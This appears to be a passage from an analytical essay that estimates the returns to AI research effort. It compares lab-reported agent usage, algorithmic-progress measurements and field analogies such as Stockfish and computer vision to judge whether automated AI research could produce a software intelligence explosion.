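Estimates of AI labour's contribution differ by a factor of a hundred depending on whether they use its opening or closing share. With the opening share, the contribution is negligible, and with the closing share, it is about half that of all other research inputs together. Neither estimate is right, because each applies to the whole period a share that held only on its first or last day. The log-mean share is the difference between the two shares divided by the logarithm of their ratio, here 0.0495 / 4.61, or about 0.011. If the share grew at a steady rate, this equals its average over the period, so the contribution of 0.11 that it gives is the right one.

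About 0.10 of that 0.11 comes from AI labour growing faster than research compute as a whole. With the log-mean share, this contribution always equals the rise in the cost share per year. A hundredfold increase from almost nothing to 5% in half a year adds 0.10, and so would a doubling from 5% to 10% in the next half-year. The same hundredfold increase would have added 0.01 if the closing share was really 0.5%, or 0.40 if it was 20%. The multiple by itself is therefore almost useless for estimating g_R, but the cost share at two known dates would be enough.

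OpenAI's later figures suggest that the larger change came after the July announcement. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes a chart of the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI agents. Spending was near zero in February 2026, reached about $150 in June, and climbed to roughly $600 by late August. In dollars, it rose about three times as much from June to August as from February to June, although it only quadrupled in the later period. Willison guesses that employees had gained access to Astra.

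OpenAI reports that its median researcher used more than $600 worth of model usage a day in mid-August, and that a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If both figures cover the same people, the average must be at least $940 a day, or $235,000 over 250 working days. These figures are based on API prices, which outside customers pay. Running the models costs OpenAI less than that if it sells them at a profit, but if chips are scarce and each internal agent displaces a paying customer, the API price is close to the true cost.

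By the same date, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Total hours are a bad measure of research labour because an agent's hour and a researcher's hour are worth different amounts. Adding them together would imply that research labour had quadrupled, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output went to high-level planning. Cost shares at least give less weight to cheaper hours.

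They also miss improvements in model capability. K measures the computing power that AI researchers run on, but a better model does more with the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore write effective AI labour as K · C^γ, where C is the model's capability and γ measures how far capability can make up for quantity. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, and set C equal to e raised to that score. Older estimates then put γ at 0.15 to 0.3, so one extra point is equivalent to 16% to 35% more inference compute. The 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8 would be equivalent to between 11 and 120 times as much compute. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the estimate of γ is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks and models. But if AI labour reaches a fifth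 of research spending, an index that counts only chips could miss a large part of the growth in effort.

Anthropic has published a measure of output instead. In the company's *When AI Builds Itself*, Favaro and Clark (2026) report that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, as Cunningham and colleagues note. The figure suggests that AI labour has become important at a second lab. It cannot be used to calculate the cost share S_K, because it does not include the cost of the AI labour. Eight times as much code also need not mean eight times as much research.

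### Ideas from outside the lab

Even a perfect count of a lab's own inputs would leave out some of the research behind its software. Labs read academic papers, copy features of rivals' models and hire people who know how the rival did it. Economists call these gains spillovers. Jones's equation can include them with one more factor, X, for research effort elsewhere:

g_A = θ · A^(−β) · R^λ · X^μ

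The exponent μ measures how strongly outside effort speeds up the lab's progress. On a balanced growth path the simple ratio then becomes:

g_A/g_R = λ/β + (μ/β) · (g_X/g_R)

The first term is the return to the lab's own research. The second is the upward bias from a drifting θ, which now depends on how fast outside effort grows.

Suppose that λ is 0.4, μ is 0.2 and β is 0.5, so the lab's own return is 0.8. If its effort triples every year while outside effort grows by 22%, the measured ratio is 0.87, which is only slightly too high. If the outside effort comes from rivals who also triple theirs every year, the ratio is 1.2. The lab would appear to be above the threshold of 1, although doubling its own effort alone would yield less than one doubling of efficiency.

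The 1.2 figure is still correct as the return when everyone doubles effort at once, (λ + μ)/β. An analyst needs 0.8 to assess whether one lab could pull away from the rest by automating its research, and 1.2 to assess what happens if all the labs automate together. When outside effort grows more slowly than the lab's own, the measured ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so it is too low for the second purpose.

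*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops a general theory of such networks, in which progress in one place feeds research in another. Cunningham and colleagues summarise its central condition using a table of everything that accumulates, such as each lab's software. The table shows the percentage by which each item's absolute rate of improvement rises when another item grows by 1%. Progress accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1.

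If two fully automated labs have the exponents above, a 1% improvement in one lab's software raises its own rate of improvement by 0.9% (1 − β + λ) and the other lab's by 0.2% (μ). In isolation, each lab's progress would slow down, because 0.9 is below 1. When ideas flow in both directions, the dominant eigenvalue is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, and progress speeds up at both labs. If the first lab learns from the second but keeps its own discoveries secret, the eigenvalue falls back to 0.9, and progress slows down at both.

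## Measuring progress in AI software

The numerator of the ratio, g_A, is harder to measure than the denominator because nobody observes software efficiency directly. Analysts can see how capable a model is, and sometimes they know roughly how much compute was used to train it. They estimate how much of its advantage over older models comes from extra compute and attribute the rest to better software. Economists estimate total factor productivity in the same way, as the residual left after accounting for the inputs they can measure. Any mistake about compute or capability therefore becomes part of the estimate of software progress.

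### A calculation with two models

An imaginary lab trains a model that scores 100 points on some index of capability. A year later it trains a second model with four times as much compute, which scores 116. Suppose the lab knows from experiments that, with unchanged software, each doubling of training compute adds 4 points. Two doublings then explain 8 of the 16 points, and the other 8 are the residual. To gain those 8 points without better software, the lab would have needed another two doublings of compute. Its software efficiency has therefore quadrupled, and g_A is ln 4, or 1.39. In general:

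g_A = (points gained per year) / k − g_T

Here g_T is the growth rate of training compute, and k is the number of points gained when the natural logarithm of training compute rises by 1. In the example, k is 4 / ln 2, or 5.8.

The answer is very sensitive to k. If each doubling of compute adds only 3 points, compute accounts for 6 of the 16 points, the other 10 correspond to 3.3 doublings, and efficiency has grown tenfold. If each doubling adds 5 points, efficiency has grown only 2.3-fold. For a lab whose research effort tripled over the year, the return is 2.1 in the first case and 0.76 in the second. An error in the compute estimate changes the efficiency estimate by the same factor. With k at 4 points, if the second model used eight times as much compute as the first, software efficiency only doubled.

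To estimate k, an analyst needs several models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same methods and data. Such families are scarce. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found enough data for three families, all generations of Meta's openly released Llama models.

### What the estimates measure

Cunningham and colleagues take their baseline estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The estimate covers pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Ho and colleagues collected results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard text-prediction tests. They then fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data. In the formula, better software has the same effect as increasing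 both quantities by a fixed percentage each year. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given result halves every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year (1.8 to 6.4).

Cunningham and colleagues round this to a factor of 3 to reach their return of 1. The unrounded figure gives 0.90.

The baseline does not match the effort data well, for two reasons. First, it leaves out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems, while g_R includes the people and chips used in those stages. This makes the estimated return too low. Second, the efficiency data cover 2012 to 2023, while the staff growth figures cover 2022 to 2025. If effort only doubled each year in the earlier period, a threefold annual gain in efficiency would mean a return of 1.6.

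A statistical problem pushes the estimate in the other direction. Developers introduced better methods and bigger training runs at the same time, so the data do not cleanly separate their effects, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge. According to a later critique by Parker Whitfill, correcting for this could shrink the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. If that applies to the entire 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolate for 2014 to 2023, the annual gain falls from 2.8-fold to about 2.2-fold.

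In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) include post-training. They measure capability by the time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. It is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. In two families of open models, they found that ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. At that rate, compute explains only part of the growth in horizons. The remaining growth is 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37.

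Ho, Denain and colleagues used the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Their central estimate is a sixfold gain a year, with a range of 1 to 50. Much of that range comes from k. The estimate is fivefold with the value of k from the first Llama generation, fourfold with the value from Llama 2, and twentyfold with the value from Llama 3.1. They distrust the Llama 3.1 value but found no good reason to drop it. The central estimate also rises to ninefold if they follow the models with the most efficient software at each date instead of the most capable ones.

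Cunningham and colleagues cite a still higher figure, a tenfold gain a year across all stages of training. It comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal newsletter article by Anson Ho from February 2026. Other estimates are closer to the baseline. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in the same month, quotes a 2025 guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about threefold that starts from the prices of open models and removes the effect of cheaper hardware.

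The highest estimate is for catch-up progress, the rate at which later developers need less compute to match an existing frontier model. In December 2025, the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated that the compute needed falls 16- to 60-fold a year. Unlike leaders, followers already know that the result is possible, and they can train on the output of a stronger model, a technique called distillation. Ho, Denain and colleagues removed distilled models from their data because the follower's training compute does not include the compute used to develop the stronger model. A follower's gains draw on the leader's research, so dividing them by one lab's research effort would make the estimated return far too high.

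The table assumes throughout that research effort triples every year. It includes two figures by Gundlach and colleagues, whose experiments on scale come next.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 1.5× | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier-size runs | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 0.7 |
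| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× (rounded) | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All stages, by time horizon | 3.5× | 1.2 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Many benchmarks combined | 6× | 1.6 |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All stages | 10× | 2.1 |
| MIRI team | Catch-up by followers | 16–60× | 2.5–3.7 |

Uncertainty about effort affects the estimated return less than uncertainty about efficiency does. If efficiency triples every year and effort grows between 2.4- and 3.2-fold, the return stays between 0.9 and 1.3. Replacing the baseline efficiency figure with the newsletter's raises the return from 1.0 to 2.1.

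### Gains that need large training runs

Most of these calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took a small modern language model, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute on their own. All the improvements together made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard type of network for language before 2017. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

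Adding published estimates for improvements they did not test brings the total to about 76-fold. This is a gain of 1.5-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, far below the baseline.

Most of the missing progress may exist only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy target for prediction error to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the early transformer. A better balance between model size and data, which also helps more at scale, contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. The product is about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year. (Cunningham and colleagues quote 2.5-fold.) Measured in logarithms, the two scale-dependent changes account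 for 88% of the gain.

These are long extrapolations. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budgets were millions of times larger than those in the smallest-scale comparison. Few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap. Cunningham and colleagues say that the results "show conclusively" that the usual model is wrong, which seems too strong for such a long extrapolation. But the transformer's advantage already grows within the tested range, so the assumption of equal savings at every scale looks hard to defend.

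The measured rate of progress depends on which old software an analyst compares with the new. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a lab that invents nothing new and trains the same kind of modern transformer every year with more compute. Its efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about twofold, so that comparison shows no progress. If the lab's effort tripled every year, the estimated return would be 0.44 using the LSTM and 0 using the ordinary transformer.

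For a software intelligence explosion, in which compute stays fixed, gains of this kind could be worth very little. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme model. The conventional assumption is that capability C is the product of software efficiency and training compute, C = A · T, so that A can always make up for T. In their alternative:

C = min(A, T) · T

Better software helps here only while A is below T. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further, even to a million, adds nothing. An automated lab with a fixed stock of chips could therefore keep discovering better algorithms indefinitely without raising its models' capability above 10,000.

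If compute grows again while A is already plentiful, capability equals T², so a fourfold increase in compute raises capability sixteenfold. An analyst who uses the conventional model divides by T and concludes that software efficiency has quadrupled, even though nobody improved the software that year. Even a return of 2 calculated from such data would not imply any acceleration on fixed hardware.

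Cunningham and colleagues reply that labs may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have large runs. A lab whose compute was growing several-fold a year had little reason to look for tricks that help only small models. If compute stayed limited, researchers, whether human or AI, would look instead for ways to make better use of small runs, as academic groups with few chips already do. Economists call this directed technical change.

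The reply is reasonable, but it replaces a measured rate of progress with an unmeasured one, the rate at which efficiency would improve if small runs were the goal. One indication of that rate is the training time needed to match GPT-2, by now a modest target, which fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or 2.5-fold a year. This is well above the 1.5-fold that Gundlach and colleagues infer for small runs, and would give a return of 0.85 if the relevant effort tripled every year. However, far fewer people work on matching GPT-2 than on frontier models, so the relevant effort could have grown at a quite different rate. An open contest to speed up the training of a small GPT-2-like model provides more detailed data on the same question.

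### Progress from data

Some of what analysts call algorithmic progress is better data. A model that trains on well-chosen text needs less compute than one that trains on spam and duplicates, and the residual includes this saving. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues state that their method cannot separate the effect of better data from that of better use of the same data. In a 2025 essay that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, Beren Millidge argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress".

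The available figures do not support the claim that better data produced most of the efficiency gain in pretraining up to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues summarise a large comparison that found most historical web datasets to be within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although its creators claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues falls short of the 22,000-fold baseline by a factor of 6.5. If better data explained that entire gap, it would account for only about a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. A tenfold gain from data would account for less than a quarter.

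Millidge's claim could still be right for recent years and for post-training, where labs spend heavily on expert-written examples and on practice environments that score a model's attempts at tasks. Outsiders have few measurements of either.

If he is right, the usual estimates of r are probably too high, because the index of effort leaves out spending on data. Suppose a lab triples its staff and experiment compute but multiplies its data budget by ten. The purchased data improve its models, but the formula attributes that improvement to the researchers. How much this matters for automated research depends on whether AI systems could produce the data themselves. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining text gives a one-time boost, whereas post-training data may be easier to expand, partly because AI systems could help design practice environments.

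### Has the pace been steady?

The simple ratio assumes that g_A is constant. Whitfill and colleagues consider departures from this unimportant, because compute grows so fast that they expect progress to settle into its long-run pace within months. Progress settles that quickly only if λ is high. When effort triples every year, half of the adjustment takes about seven and a half months if λ is 1, but just over two years if λ is 0.3.

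The 2024 baseline is weak evidence for a steady pace, because Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed a constant rate of progress in their main formula. They also tested versions in which the rate could change once, at the start of a year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the change in every version, but the difference was large only for 2017. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up and warned that their test could easily miss a smaller one. Their data end in 2023, before most of the events that might have changed the pace.

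Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for a change in how fast frontier models improve and found one in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year before then and by 0.69 afterwards, on a scale where GPT-5 is about one unit above GPT-4.

Capability depends on compute as well as software, so this is not yet a change in g_A. The residual formula allows a rough separation. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, their average k of 0.168 implies that it contributed 0.25 units a year in both periods. Software then contributed 0.10 units before the break and 0.44 after it:

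| | Before April 2024 | After April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability units gained per year | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Due to training compute | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Due to software (the residual) | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Yearly gain in software efficiency | 1.8× | 13× |
| g_A / g_R, if effort triples every year | 0.5 | 2.4 |

Capability growth less than doubled after the break, but g_A rose more than fourfold because the calculation subtracts the same amount for compute from both periods. For compute to explain the entire change, training runs would have had to grow more than thirtyfold a year after the break. If this calculation is even roughly right, the assumption of constant progress fails in the years with the best data on effort.

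The break is uncertain. The 1.95-fold acceleration falls just short of the twofold threshold that Ho, Denain and colleagues set for detection, and their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in artificial data that had none. The values of k also come from older models. However, METR's time horizons also suggest an acceleration, since their doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four during 2024.

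Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the most likely cause. Every model that advanced the frontier in the year after September 2024 was a reasoning model, although the estimated break comes several months before the first of them. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was worth up to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, or about two years of progress at the baseline rate of threefold a year. If the switch produced a one-time gain, the average rate over 2024 and 2025 overstates the sustained rate of progress.

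Part of the gain also arguably comes from more compute rather than better software. Reasoning models cost much more to run, and some of their extra capability comes from the additional compute they use to answer each question. Labs probably began with very little compute for the reinforcement learning that trains these models to reason, so they could multiply it quickly for a while. An analyst who does not know about that compute will mistake its effects for better software.

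This is hard to check, because reliable figures for training compute become scarce after 2024. Cunningham and colleagues list these figures among the data they would most like labs to publish, and add that labs have released few results on how capability scales with reinforcement learning. In the example of the two models, if the estimate of the second model's compute is off by a factor of two in either direction, the efficiency gain could be anywhere from twofold to eightfold, and the return anywhere from 0.6 to 1.9.

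The labs know how much compute they used. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. This is evidence against a large jump from automated research at one company. But the pace can also change for other reasons, such as a new training method or more chips, and a change much smaller than a doubling would make the formula inaccurate.

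## Estimates from the wider economy and other software fields

Frontier labs publish too little about their staff, chips and training runs for outsiders to calculate a reliable return. Forecasters have therefore borrowed values of r from the US economy, computer hardware, a chess program and several branches of computer science, which have better records. These values range from about 0.25 to 7, so the forecast depends heavily on which field AI research resembles.

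### The US economy

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. If an economy keeps growing at 2% a year while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less growth than before. They found this decline in research productivity in every area they studied.

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This shows that β is above 0, which is a much weaker claim than r being below 1. At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled more than twenty times over the period, while research effort doubled a little over four times, so the return is around 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates from earlier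 work by Davidson, about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though they think both may be somewhat too high.

For the US economy as a whole, the return is far lower. Here A is total factor productivity, and R is investment in intellectual property divided by an estimate of researchers' pay. Bloom and colleagues estimated β by comparing research productivity, g_A/R, in two widely separated decades:

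β = (fall in ln(g_A/R)) / (rise in ln A)

This is the exact correction for a boom, rearranged and with λ set to 1. It does not require balanced growth, because g_A can differ between the two decades. Erdil and colleagues report a β of about 3.1, which gives a return of 1/3.1, or about 0.32. At that β, a country whose productivity has risen by 10% needs about a third more researchers to keep growing at the same rate.

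Erdil and colleagues fitted the same data with a model that includes random fluctuations and obtained a return of 0.245. The simple ratio, 1.41% / 5.15% = 0.27, is close to both estimates, as expected for an economy that has grown steadily. To measure the precision of their estimate, Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 simulated or resampled versions of the data, a method called bootstrapping. In six of these fits λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. The other 94 gave a median return of 0.25 with a standard error of only 0.056.

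This result is less firm than it looks because it depends on the assumption that this measure of effort drives productivity at all, which the data do not establish. The measure also has obvious weaknesses. For instance, it takes researchers' pay to be the average pay of men with at least four years of college, but a graduate in 1949 was a different sort of worker from a graduate in 2015. Bloom and colleagues knew how hard it is to match effort to results. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but it depends on research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to add up that research.

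A return of 0.25 would rule out a software intelligence explosion if it applied to AI software, but the wider economy could still grow explosively. Erdil and colleagues consider a model in which the capital stock drives research and part of the economy's output is used to expand that stock. In this model growth explodes if r + α is above 1, where α is the percentage by which output rises when the capital stock grows by 1%. With r at 0.25, α would have to exceed 0.75. The threshold for r is lower here because the economy can keep building machines, whereas a software explosion is limited to the chips that already exist.

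### Stockfish

Of the software that Erdil and colleagues studied, the chess program Stockfish has by far the best records. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, which they had to convert into compute. A chess program plays better when it has more time to calculate, and the Stockfish project has published figures on how much better. From these figures, Erdil and colleagues treat a gain of ΔE points as equivalent to multiplying computing time by e^(ΔE/143), so a new version that is 99 points stronger counts as twice as efficient.

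The estimated return is inversely proportional to this exchange rate. If doubling computing time were worth 82 points instead of 99, the same records would give an r of 1 instead of 0.83.

The fitted model adds chance to Jones's equation. A^β grows in random steps, and research effort determines how many happen per day. If R^λ doubles, two days' worth of steps happen in one day. Most steps are small, but the model allows occasional large jumps, such as the one in 2020 when the developers introduced a neural network. Erdil and colleagues chose the values of λ and β that make the actual record most probable. The pace of progress can vary in this model, so the estimate does not require balanced growth.

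Unlike the US data, the Stockfish data provide some evidence that effort matters. A test of the hypothesis that effort has no effect (λ = 0) gives a p-value of 0.004. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80% of the record and used it to predict the rest, once with λ free and once with λ fixed at 0. The model with λ free gave the actual outcome about 16 times the probability that the other did, which they call only a slight advantage.

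The return of 0.83 is only just over one standard error below the threshold of 1. Epoch AI regards it as weak evidence against an explosion, provided that AI research resembles improving a chess program. The analogy is loose in one important respect, because the estimate measures effort by the number of tests, which is closer to experiment compute than to researchers' labour. If the number of developers grew more slowly than the number of tests, a calculation based on developers would give a higher return.

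### Four fields with one data point each

For most software, the only record of progress is an average growth rate over several years. Erdil and colleagues found such averages for four fields. In computer vision, efficiency means how little compute it takes to train a system that recognises images. In reinforcement learning, it means how little practice a system needs to learn by trial and error. The other two fields involve older programs that solve well-defined mathematical problems. SAT solvers look for a way to make a long logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule.

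Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of people who had published on each subject, according to OpenAlex, a database of scholarly papers. The growth in authors in the table follows from their other figures.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubles every | Authors grow by, per year | Simple ratio | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 89% | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
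| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 58% | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 9% | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 8% | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

The medians and intervals come from a Bayesian calculation. Before looking at the data, Erdil and colleagues gave λ and β the same wide prior distribution, a half-Cauchy with a median of 1 and 90% of its probability between 0.08 and 12.7. The implied prior for r also has a median of 1, with 90% of its probability between 0.027 and 37.5.

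Using one average growth rate greatly narrows the range for r. For computer vision, the top of the 90% interval was 1,400 times the bottom before the calculation and three times after it. The separate exponents remain almost unknown, with λ anywhere between 0.29 and 6.0. The median for λ is above 1 in all four fields, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Few economists would expect that, given how much research teams duplicate each other's work. The Stockfish estimate of λ was also well below 1, at 0.39.

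For computer vision, the Bayesian method adds little to the simple ratio except a realistic error range. Jones's equation also contains the constant θ, and a single growth rate provides very little information about it. Erdil and colleagues chose a prior under which efficiency typically starts out growing at r times the growth rate of effort, as it would on a balanced growth path, because growth in many fields looks roughly like that. The calculation therefore favours balanced growth, though it does not strictly require it, and an average rate cannot show whether progress was speeding up.

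This is a weakness because the computer vision data cover the first decade of deep learning, when the number of authors nearly doubled every year. If that growth was a boom and λ was low, the true return was higher than 1.44.

Which authors are counted matters at least as much. Erdil and colleagues counted only papers that OpenAlex labels as both computer vision and deep learning, and there were few of these in 2012. They point out that in a new field, narrow measures of effort often grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base. If all computer vision researchers were counted, and their number had grown by 40% a year, the ratio would be 2.7.

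The estimate for SAT solvers is the highest of the four but has the weakest data. Its two-year doubling time comes from a statement in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. Epoch AI says r is not statistically significantly above 1 in any of the four fields, although the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. This caution seems right, given the source of the doubling time.

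Eth and Davidson add a rough estimate for algorithms in general. In a survey of many types of algorithm, the median improvement on large problems was 28% a year. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year between 1970 and 2014, and dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of about 4. This method requires balanced growth, and Eth and Davidson advise taking the estimate with "an especially large grain of salt". In the same survey, nearly half of the types of algorithm hardly improved. People tend to measure progress in fields that have made some, so a list of well-documented fields probably gives too favourable a picture of software research.

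### From computer vision to AI research

Epoch AI gives Stockfish the most weight because its data are the best. Eth and Davidson prefer computer vision because it is the closest of these fields to frontier AI. Both choices are defensible, but they put the starting estimate on opposite sides of 1.

Neither field includes everything that a frontier lab does, so Eth and Davidson adjusted the figures by judgement. They allowed up to a doubling for post-training and for methods that make models run faster, and plausibly another doubling for new capabilities. This gave a return of roughly 1 to 4. They then reduced it to roughly 0.5 to 2 because the definition of a software intelligence explosion requires hardware to be held constant.

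Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) followed a little over four months later and replaced these ranges with a chain of explicit steps. It estimates the return to cognitive labour, which is how many times software doubles when the labour of human or AI researchers doubles and experiment compute stays fixed. Its model defines research effort as L^α · C^(1−α), where L is cognitive labour, C is experiment compute and α is the weight of labour. The return to cognitive labour is αλ/β. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates when this return is above 1.

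The chain starts from the computer vision estimate of 1.4.

The first adjustment is for capability. A lab that doubles its training efficiency can train the same model with half the compute, or use the same compute to train a better model. The better model may be worth more to research than twice as many copies of the old one. Forethought cites small machine-learning experiments in which the improvement was worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity that suggest about 2.5. It settles on 2, so each doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings of software, and the return rises to 2.8. Tadepalli's objection that no number of first-year students can replace an outstanding researcher applies to this step because, if he is right, an improvement in quality can't be converted into a fixed number of extra copies.

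Next, Forethought raises the return to 4 to account for post-training, which the computer vision data leave out. There is good evidence that post-training matters. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single technique often improved results on particular tasks as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. But Forethought's factor of 1.45 is a judgement, and so is its allowance for diminishing returns when the underlying model stays the same. The step also counts the gains from post-training but not the people who produced them, since they are not among the computer vision papers' authors. Counting them would make the factor smaller.

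The third adjustment lowers the return from 4 to 3 because computer vision researchers had more compute for experiments every year, and researchers in the scenario would not. Forethought considers a modest reduction sufficient because the most important experiments are about as large as the training runs of leading models. Those runs grew along with the supply of compute, so labs could not do many more experiments of that size than before.

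The final result depends on this argument. With labour and compute weighted equally, as in Forethought's central case, its own formula gives a reduction from 4 to 3 if experiment compute grew only a third as fast as the number of researchers. If the two grew equally fast, the formula gives a reduction from 4 to 2, and the final result would be 0.8 instead of 1.2.

Forethought then adjusts its estimate for hardware staying at a fixed scale. In the past, bigger machines made new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, and researchers could find easy improvements at each new scale. To remove these gains, Forethought compares two measurements of progress in image recognition. OpenAI found that the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. Epoch AI's estimate of 9 months also includes progress at larger scales. Multiplying 3 by 9/16 gives 1.7. The two studies used different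 methods and cover different years, so the gap between them may have other causes. But experiments on language models by Gundlach and colleagues imply almost the same factor. They estimate progress of 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.1-fold for frontier-size runs. The ratio of the logarithmic growth rates is 0.55, close to the 0.56 (9/16) that Forethought uses.

The last step lowers the return from 1.7 to 1.2, because the return should fall as software approaches its limits. Forethought guesses that AI software can become about ten billion times as efficient before further progress becomes impossible. It assumes that the return falls by an equal amount with every tenfold gain and reaches zero at the limit, so three tenfold gains by 2030 would lower it by 0.5. The 1.7 is therefore an estimate for current research on fixed hardware, and the 1.2 is a forecast for around 2030.

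There is little evidence about where the limit lies. In an online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of its authors said the estimate came from asking various people how far efficiency could improve beyond the human brain and having others review the answers, and agreed that the range should be much wider. The steady decline in returns is also an assumption. Eth and Davidson point out that, over several decades, the costs of transistors and solar panels have fallen by a steady proportion with each doubling of cumulative production. This suggests that returns can stay constant for a long time, although part of the fall in costs probably came from manufacturing experience rather than research.

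The table expresses each adjustment as a factor. Its last column shows what Forethought's final estimate would have been without that one adjustment.

| Step | Factor | Return after this step | Final estimate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | – | 1.4 | – |
| Count gains in capability | × 2 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Add post-training | × 1.45 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Fix experiment compute | × 0.75 | 3 | 1.6 |
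| Fix the scale of hardware | × 0.56 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Allow for declining returns | × 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The final estimate is above the threshold by a factor of 1.2, and each of the five adjustments changes the estimate by a larger factor than that. The two upward adjustments together multiply the return by 2.9, and the three downward ones divide it by 3.4. The result is close to the starting point only because they happen to nearly cancel out. Removing either upward adjustment would put the final estimate below 1, and so would starting from Stockfish's 0.83, which would become 0.7.

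Forethought calls the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It uses a range for the return from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three on either side of 1.2, and treats equal proportional steps within that range as equally likely. On that assumption, 58% of the probability lies above 1, which is why Forethought says progress would probably (about 60%) accelerate after full automation. The percentage depends on the midpoint and width chosen for the range, so it is no better supported than they are. With a midpoint of 0.8 and the same factor of three on either side, it would be 40%.

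Even at the midpoint, the acceleration would be gentle. Forethought's central values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, so each doubling of software would at first take only about 3% less time than the one before. The return also falls as software improves, so in the central case progress speeds up for a while, then starts to slow down after training efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten.

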